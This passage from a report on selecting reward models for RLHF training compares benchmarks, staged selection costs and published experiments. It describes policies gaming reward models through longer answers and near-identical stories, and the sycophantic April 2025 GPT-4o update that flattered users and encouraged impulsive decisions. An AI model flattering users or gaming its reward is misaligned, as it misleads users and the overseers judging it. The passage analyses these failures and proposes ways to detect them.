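| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Chatbot Arena, personalised | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| PRISM, personalised | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives most of its weight to the top of a ranking. Under the paper's formula, a random ranking of the six reward models would score 0.70 on average, so the rival benchmarks did no better than chance. The new benchmark's high NDCG scores come mostly from putting the best reward model first. Its Spearman correlations are low, and a random ranking would reach 0.37 or higher about one time in four.

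Ma and colleagues defend their rankings by noting that each accuracy is measured on hundreds of pairs per subject. That makes the accuracies precise, but doesn't make up for the small number of reward models. The comparison also favours the new benchmark, because the final evaluation tested the policies on that benchmark's questions.

The next table gives the six reward models' accuracy and the judge's average scores. The untrained policy scored 0.136.

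| Reward model | Accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The PPO runs had no KL penalty, which may explain why two policies did worse than the untrained one. The policy trained with InternLM2-20B-Reward saw its score on arts questions fall from 0.123 to 0.007. The PPO ranking may therefore partly reflect which runs failed.

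The least accurate reward model, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, came second with both methods. In the Princeton experiments, it produced the worst of the 13 policies for both Llama models and for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but the best for OLMo-2-1B-SFT. No single accuracy score, however weighted, could have predicted all of these results.

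## Choosing a reward model during development

No quick test has reliably picked the best reward model for training, but several can identify bad ones. A developer can therefore use these tests to discard candidates and do training runs only with the few that remain. Earlier studies support the individual steps, but none has tested the whole sequence.

### Four stages and their cost

Suppose a developer has ten candidate reward models. The current policy generates 16 answers to each of 1,000 prompts like those users send, and all ten reward models can score the same 16,000 answers. Training runs can't share answers this way, because each policy changes as it learns and must generate its own.

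The RLHF stage in *Nemotron-Cascade* used 128 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt for about 800 steps, a total of about 819,200 answers, or 51 times the shared pool. The table applies the same batch size to a hypothetical selection.

| Stage | Candidates | New answers written | Other main cost | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 1,000 pairs from the pool | 10 | 16,000 | 1,000 human comparisons | Reward models that misjudge the developer's own prompts |
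| Best-of-16 on the pool | 6 | None | 16,000 ratings by an independent judge | Reward models that give their top scores to bad answers |
| Runs of 100 steps, three seeds each | 3 | 921,600 | Nine short training runs | Slow learning, early collapse, fast growth in length |
| Runs of 800 steps | 2 | 1,638,400 | Two long training runs and human votes | Late collapse, damage to other skills |

The four stages take about 2.6 million answers, compared with 8.2 million for a full run with each of the ten candidates. These counts exclude the compute used to update the policy's weights, which happens only in the training runs.

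### Tests on the shared answers

For the accuracy test, people compare two of the policy's answers to each prompt. Wen and colleagues' simulations and the Princeton experiments provide good support for using the developer's own prompts, but the evidence for using the policy's answers is mixed.

With a thousand pairs, a developer can detect only fairly large differences in accuracy between candidates. Suppose two candidates disagree on 200 of them, and one is right on 115 of these and the other on 85. Their accuracies differ by 3 points, but two equally good candidates would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in 25. The developer should drop candidates that are clearly behind, or that fail badly in one category, and not try to rank the rest.

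For best-of-N, an independent judge rates all 16,000 answers once, and the developer reuses those ratings for every candidate reward model. The developer can calculate the average quality of the chosen answers for any N up to 16. If quality rises up to N = 4 and then falls, the reward model is overrating some bad answers. The developer can also use the same scores to check whether a candidate favours long answers and how much its scores vary between answers to one prompt.

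If the product will use best-of-N, selection can end at this stage. For training, this stage can only rule out candidates, because Malik and colleagues found that good best-of-16 results did not carry over to PPO when the reward model came from outside the policy's lineage.

### What to watch in the short runs

The reward model's score can rise while quality falls, so the developer also needs a measure that the reward model did not influence, such as checked answers, human votes on a sample, or a judge from another model family. It helps to plot this measure against KL divergence from the starting policy as well as against training steps. After 100 steps, one policy may be 5 nats from its starting point and another 20, so comparing them at equal steps mixes the effect of reward model quality with the effect of training speed.

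Answer length is easy to track. If length and reward rise together while the independent measure stays flat, the policy is probably scoring higher by writing longer answers.

A short training run can end before the policy's quality starts to fall. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* trained policies of four sizes on creative writing, all with the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best quality around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when the recorded runs ended at about step 460. A 100-step test would have ended before any of these peaks.

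The developer should therefore save checkpoints often and keep one from before the decline. But picking the checkpoint with the highest of many noisy scores tends to overestimate its quality. Olmo 3 reports evaluation noise on AlpacaEval with a standard deviation of 1.24 points. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of ten equally good checkpoints would appear 1.9 points better than it is, on average. The developer can remove this error by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and measuring its quality on another.

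Differences between seeds can also make one candidate look better by chance. In Malik and colleagues' study, two matching PPO runs differed by 0.8 points. If chance differences are usually that large, a gap of less than about 0.9 points between two candidates with three seeds each could easily be luck.

Running this stage on a smaller policy would save more, and there is some evidence that it would rank the reward models in the same order. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* trained Qwen2.5 policies with 7 and 32 billion parameters using seven reward models, and the order of the seven by average result over 20 benchmarks was the same at both sizes. The seven differed widely, however, so the order of closer candidates might still change with policy size. The best point to stop training may also change, since the larger policies in the creative-writing experiment peaked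 sooner.

### Nemotron-Cascade: four sizes of reward model

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (December 2025) describes selecting a reward model mainly with the first RewardBench. The team also trained policies with several candidates, which were based on Qwen2.5 chat models of four sizes.

| Size of reward model | Score on the first RewardBench |
|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 92.0 |
| 14 billion | 93.2 |
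| 32 billion | 93.6 |
| 72 billion | 95.2 |

The benchmark did reveal one severe failure. A reward model built on Qwen3-14B in its reasoning mode scored 46.4, below chance, while the same model with reasoning turned off scored 91.7.

For the training comparison, the team used an earlier 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, as the policy. They measured chat quality on Arena-Hard, both with and without style control, which adjusts for length and formatting. The 72-billion-parameter reward model gave the best style-controlled result. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy scored substantially lower with style control than without it. The training curves showed that this was because its answers kept getting longer as the reward rose. Length was much more stable under the largest reward model.

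The choice of reward model also affected skills that the RLHF prompts did not cover. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, was about 3 per cent higher with the 72-billion-parameter reward model than with the 7-billion-parameter one. *Nemotron-Cascade* is inconsistent about code. Its text reports differences within 1 per cent, but a chart caption reports noticeable losses with the smaller reward models.

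The team suggests that RewardBench scores matched the training results imperfectly because the benchmark is nearly saturated above 90, where small gains matter less than whether a policy can exploit the reward model. A developer who saw only the benchmark scores, 92.0 and 95.2, could easily accept the smaller model to save computation.

The team also tried to stabilise training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, which was prone to collapse. The table shows the best checkpoint before each collapse as they added techniques.

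| Techniques | Step | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style control | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| The same, with the loss averaged within each answer first | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| The same, with rewards squeezed between −1 and 1 | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

The last row scores best on plain Arena-Hard, while the middle row scores best on maths and on Arena-Hard with style control. The gaps of one or two points may be noise, but the example shows how the choice of measure can decide which setup wins. Reward models are also harder to compare because a weak one may need settings that a strong one does not. Training with the 72-billion-parameter reward model was stable without these techniques and gave similar or slightly better results.

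This is good evidence about size, since the four reward models share a model family and a training method, but weaker evidence about reward models in general. The comparison used one policy, and the researchers do not report repeating the runs with different seeds.

### Other published comparisons

In the creative-writing experiments, larger reward models also generally trained better policies, even when the reward model was larger than the policy. With judges that give only a verdict, replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion one raised the peak rating of a 4-billion policy from 1488 to 1719. Keeping the smaller judge and doubling the size of the policy gave almost the same result, 1736. The pattern was less consistent with reasoning judges, as the 8-billion one trained a slightly better policy than the 14-billion one.

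A developer who chose between reasoning and verdict-only judges by accuracy would usually have picked the worse one for training. Reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but verdict-only judges trained the policy with the higher peak performance in seven of eight matched settings. Earlier checkpoints of a reward model may also be worth testing as separate candidates. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a checkpoint with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3 per cent.

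Most of these ratings come from a learned evaluator that gives only verdicts, belongs to the same model family as the judges and supplied their training labels, so the ratings may favour verdict-only judges. When the researchers asked a different model to compare stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the story from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to be conclusive.

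*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* introduces POLAR, a reward model that first learns to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model. During RLHF, it scores the policy's answer by comparing it with a reference answer. When the team left out the first training step to test whether it mattered, the reward models still did well on preference tests. But policies trained with them scored lower on average, at 59.5 instead of 62.6 for the smaller version of POLAR and 60.8 instead of 63.2 for the larger. A team that relied only on the preference tests might have dropped the step.

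POLAR's lead over rival reward models is harder to interpret because its developers ran the comparison and the rivals received no reference answers during training. When the developers removed both the reference answers and the first step, the policy trained with the smaller version of POLAR averaged 57.6, slightly below all the rivals' policies.

These comparisons come from projects that publish their models and methods. Companies behind the leading commercial chatbots disclose much less about how they choose reward models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about a failed update. It lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer as things its reward signals are meant to capture. It does not identify the reward models or explain how the company weighted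 and compared them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether companies with larger budgets have solved the problem of choosing a reward model or can just afford more full training runs.

### Deciding which outcome to predict

A reward model can improve one outcome while damaging another. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, the RLHF stage raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without reasoning by 20.1 points on Arena-Hard, but lowered it by 20.7 on the instruction-following test IFEval. The paper attributes the drop to overlap between the two kinds of prompt and to a reward model that favours qualities people like over strict obedience. The next training stage repaired the loss, but a developer without such a stage would have released a model that was more likeable but worse at following instructions such as word limits.

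An average score can hide losses on individual benchmarks. *R-Align* reports scores on eight benchmarks for policies trained from Qwen3-8B with six versions of Qwen3 judges. Every policy had a higher average score than Qwen3-8B but scored lower on AIME 2025 and the science test GPQA. The judge that produced the best policy also varied by benchmark.

| Benchmark | Starting policy | Best trained policy | Judge that trained it | Policy with the best average |
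|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2 (chat) | 26.5 | 60.2 | Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 60.2 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 42.9 | 58.6 | Qwen3-14B, unmodified | 55.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.8 | 51.5 | Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 49.4 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 32.0 | 35.0 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 31.6 |

Chat scores had the most room to improve, so they largely determined the average. A company selling a coding assistant would want to weight the benchmarks differently, and it needs to choose the weights before it sees the results. Otherwise it can nearly always find a benchmark where its favourite candidate wins.

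A developer can pick a main outcome and set limits on the others. For example, it might choose the reward model whose policy wins the most votes from the developer's own users, as long as maths accuracy falls by no more than one point and answers grow by no more than 10 per cent. A similar limit on IFEval scores would have caught the fall on that benchmark.

Some faults need a separate test. In one of the creative-writing settings, 94 per cent of the stories from the verdict-only policy's best checkpoint began with the same line. The evaluator compared stories one pair at a time, so it could rate each one highly without detecting that they were nearly alike.

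### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even votes from real users can be misleading. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI writes that the update's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer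 who writes about language models, considered that decision the company's biggest mistake in the affair.

The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early explanation, OpenAI said it believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the cause, so its explanation is plausible but not demonstrated. If it is right, testing reward signals one at a time is not enough, and the last stage of selection has to use the exact mixture of signals that will train the released model.

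The A/B tests were also less independent of training than they appeared. Their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the same kind of feedback had helped train the model. A policy that learned to win approval by agreeing with people would look better both in training and in the tests. A stronger correlation between reward model scores and user ratings would not have revealed this problem, because the ratings also rewarded agreement.

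Another weakness was the timing of the feedback. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may enjoy hearing that a risky plan is brilliant and regret the advice a month later, but a vote cast straight after the answer records only the enjoyment.

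OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. A developer could apply the same rule earlier, when choosing a reward model. For example, they could show the policy the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and check whether it praises the user's plan more. If the difference grows during a short training run, the reward model is probably encouraging flattery, regardless of users' ratings.

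### Checkable rewards and written criteria

For many tasks, developers now avoid having to choose a reward model by using a program to check the model's answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* trains its models in five steps: human preferences, exact instructions, maths, programming and software repair. Only the first relies entirely on a reward model trained on preference pairs. In the maths step, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and in the programming step, it runs the code. The team considered these checks so much more reliable than a reward model that it removed maths and competitive programming prompts from the RLHF stage. In an early experiment, including the maths prompts lowered AIME 2025 performance by 2 per cent.

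A checker has blind spots of its own. If the prompt asks for a summary in at most 300 words, a program that counts words gives full marks to a terrible summary of 250. When the team trained with such a checker alone, scores for general chat quality fell. For its dedicated reasoning models, it therefore combined the two kinds of reward:

reward = 1 + σ(z) if the answer obeys the instruction, and 0 if it does not.

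Here z is the reward model's score for an answer, measured in standard deviations from the average for that prompt's group of answers. A summary that follows the rule gets a reward of 1.73 if its score is one standard deviation above average and 1.27 if it is one below. A 350-word summary gets zero, even if it is excellent, because it breaks the rule. A high score can no longer make up for a broken rule, but the reward model's quality still matters because its scores determine which of the rule-following answers the policy learns to imitate.

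Developers can also face a choice of reward model when a direct check exists but is hard to run at scale. Running test suites for thousands of software repairs requires a separate environment for each, which limits the amount of training data. *Nemotron-Cascade* instead prompts a 72-billion-parameter language model to judge whether a proposed repair does the same thing as the human one, and uses the probability of "yes" as the main part of the reward. The team compared this with a simpler measure of textual similarity by training a policy with each. On realistic repairs, the language model's judgements raised the success rate from 38.8 to 42.3 per cent, while textual similarity raised it to 41.2. Confirming a 1.1-point gap would take repeated training runs, but the team was right to compare the rewards by the performance of the trained policies.

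Written criteria, often called rubrics, let developers check answers to tasks that have no answer key. The developer asks several narrow questions, such as whether a reply to a patient mentions when to see a doctor, instead of asking whether the answer is good. *RLBFF* (2025) draws yes-or-no principles from human feedback, as a middle way between preference scores and checkable rewards. One of its comparisons uses helpfulness as the only principle. An answer is a "yes" if all three annotators rated it mostly or perfectly helpful, and a "no" if they rated it slightly helpful or not helpful.

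Scoring answers against a list of criteria makes a reward easier to inspect, because a developer can see which ones an answer failed. But a model still has to judge each criterion, and it can be wrong. If it judges each of five criteria correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it gets all five right for only 59 per cent of answers. A policy can also meet every criterion while neglecting a requirement the list leaves out. The developer therefore has to choose the judging model and test it on the policy's own answers, much as with any other reward model.

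Learned reward models remain most useful for tasks where quality is partly a matter of taste or tact, such as ordinary conversation, fiction and personal advice. The choice of reward model matters most on these tasks, but developers also have the least reliable outcomes to test it against, because human votes are noisiest and flattery is hardest to distinguish from help.
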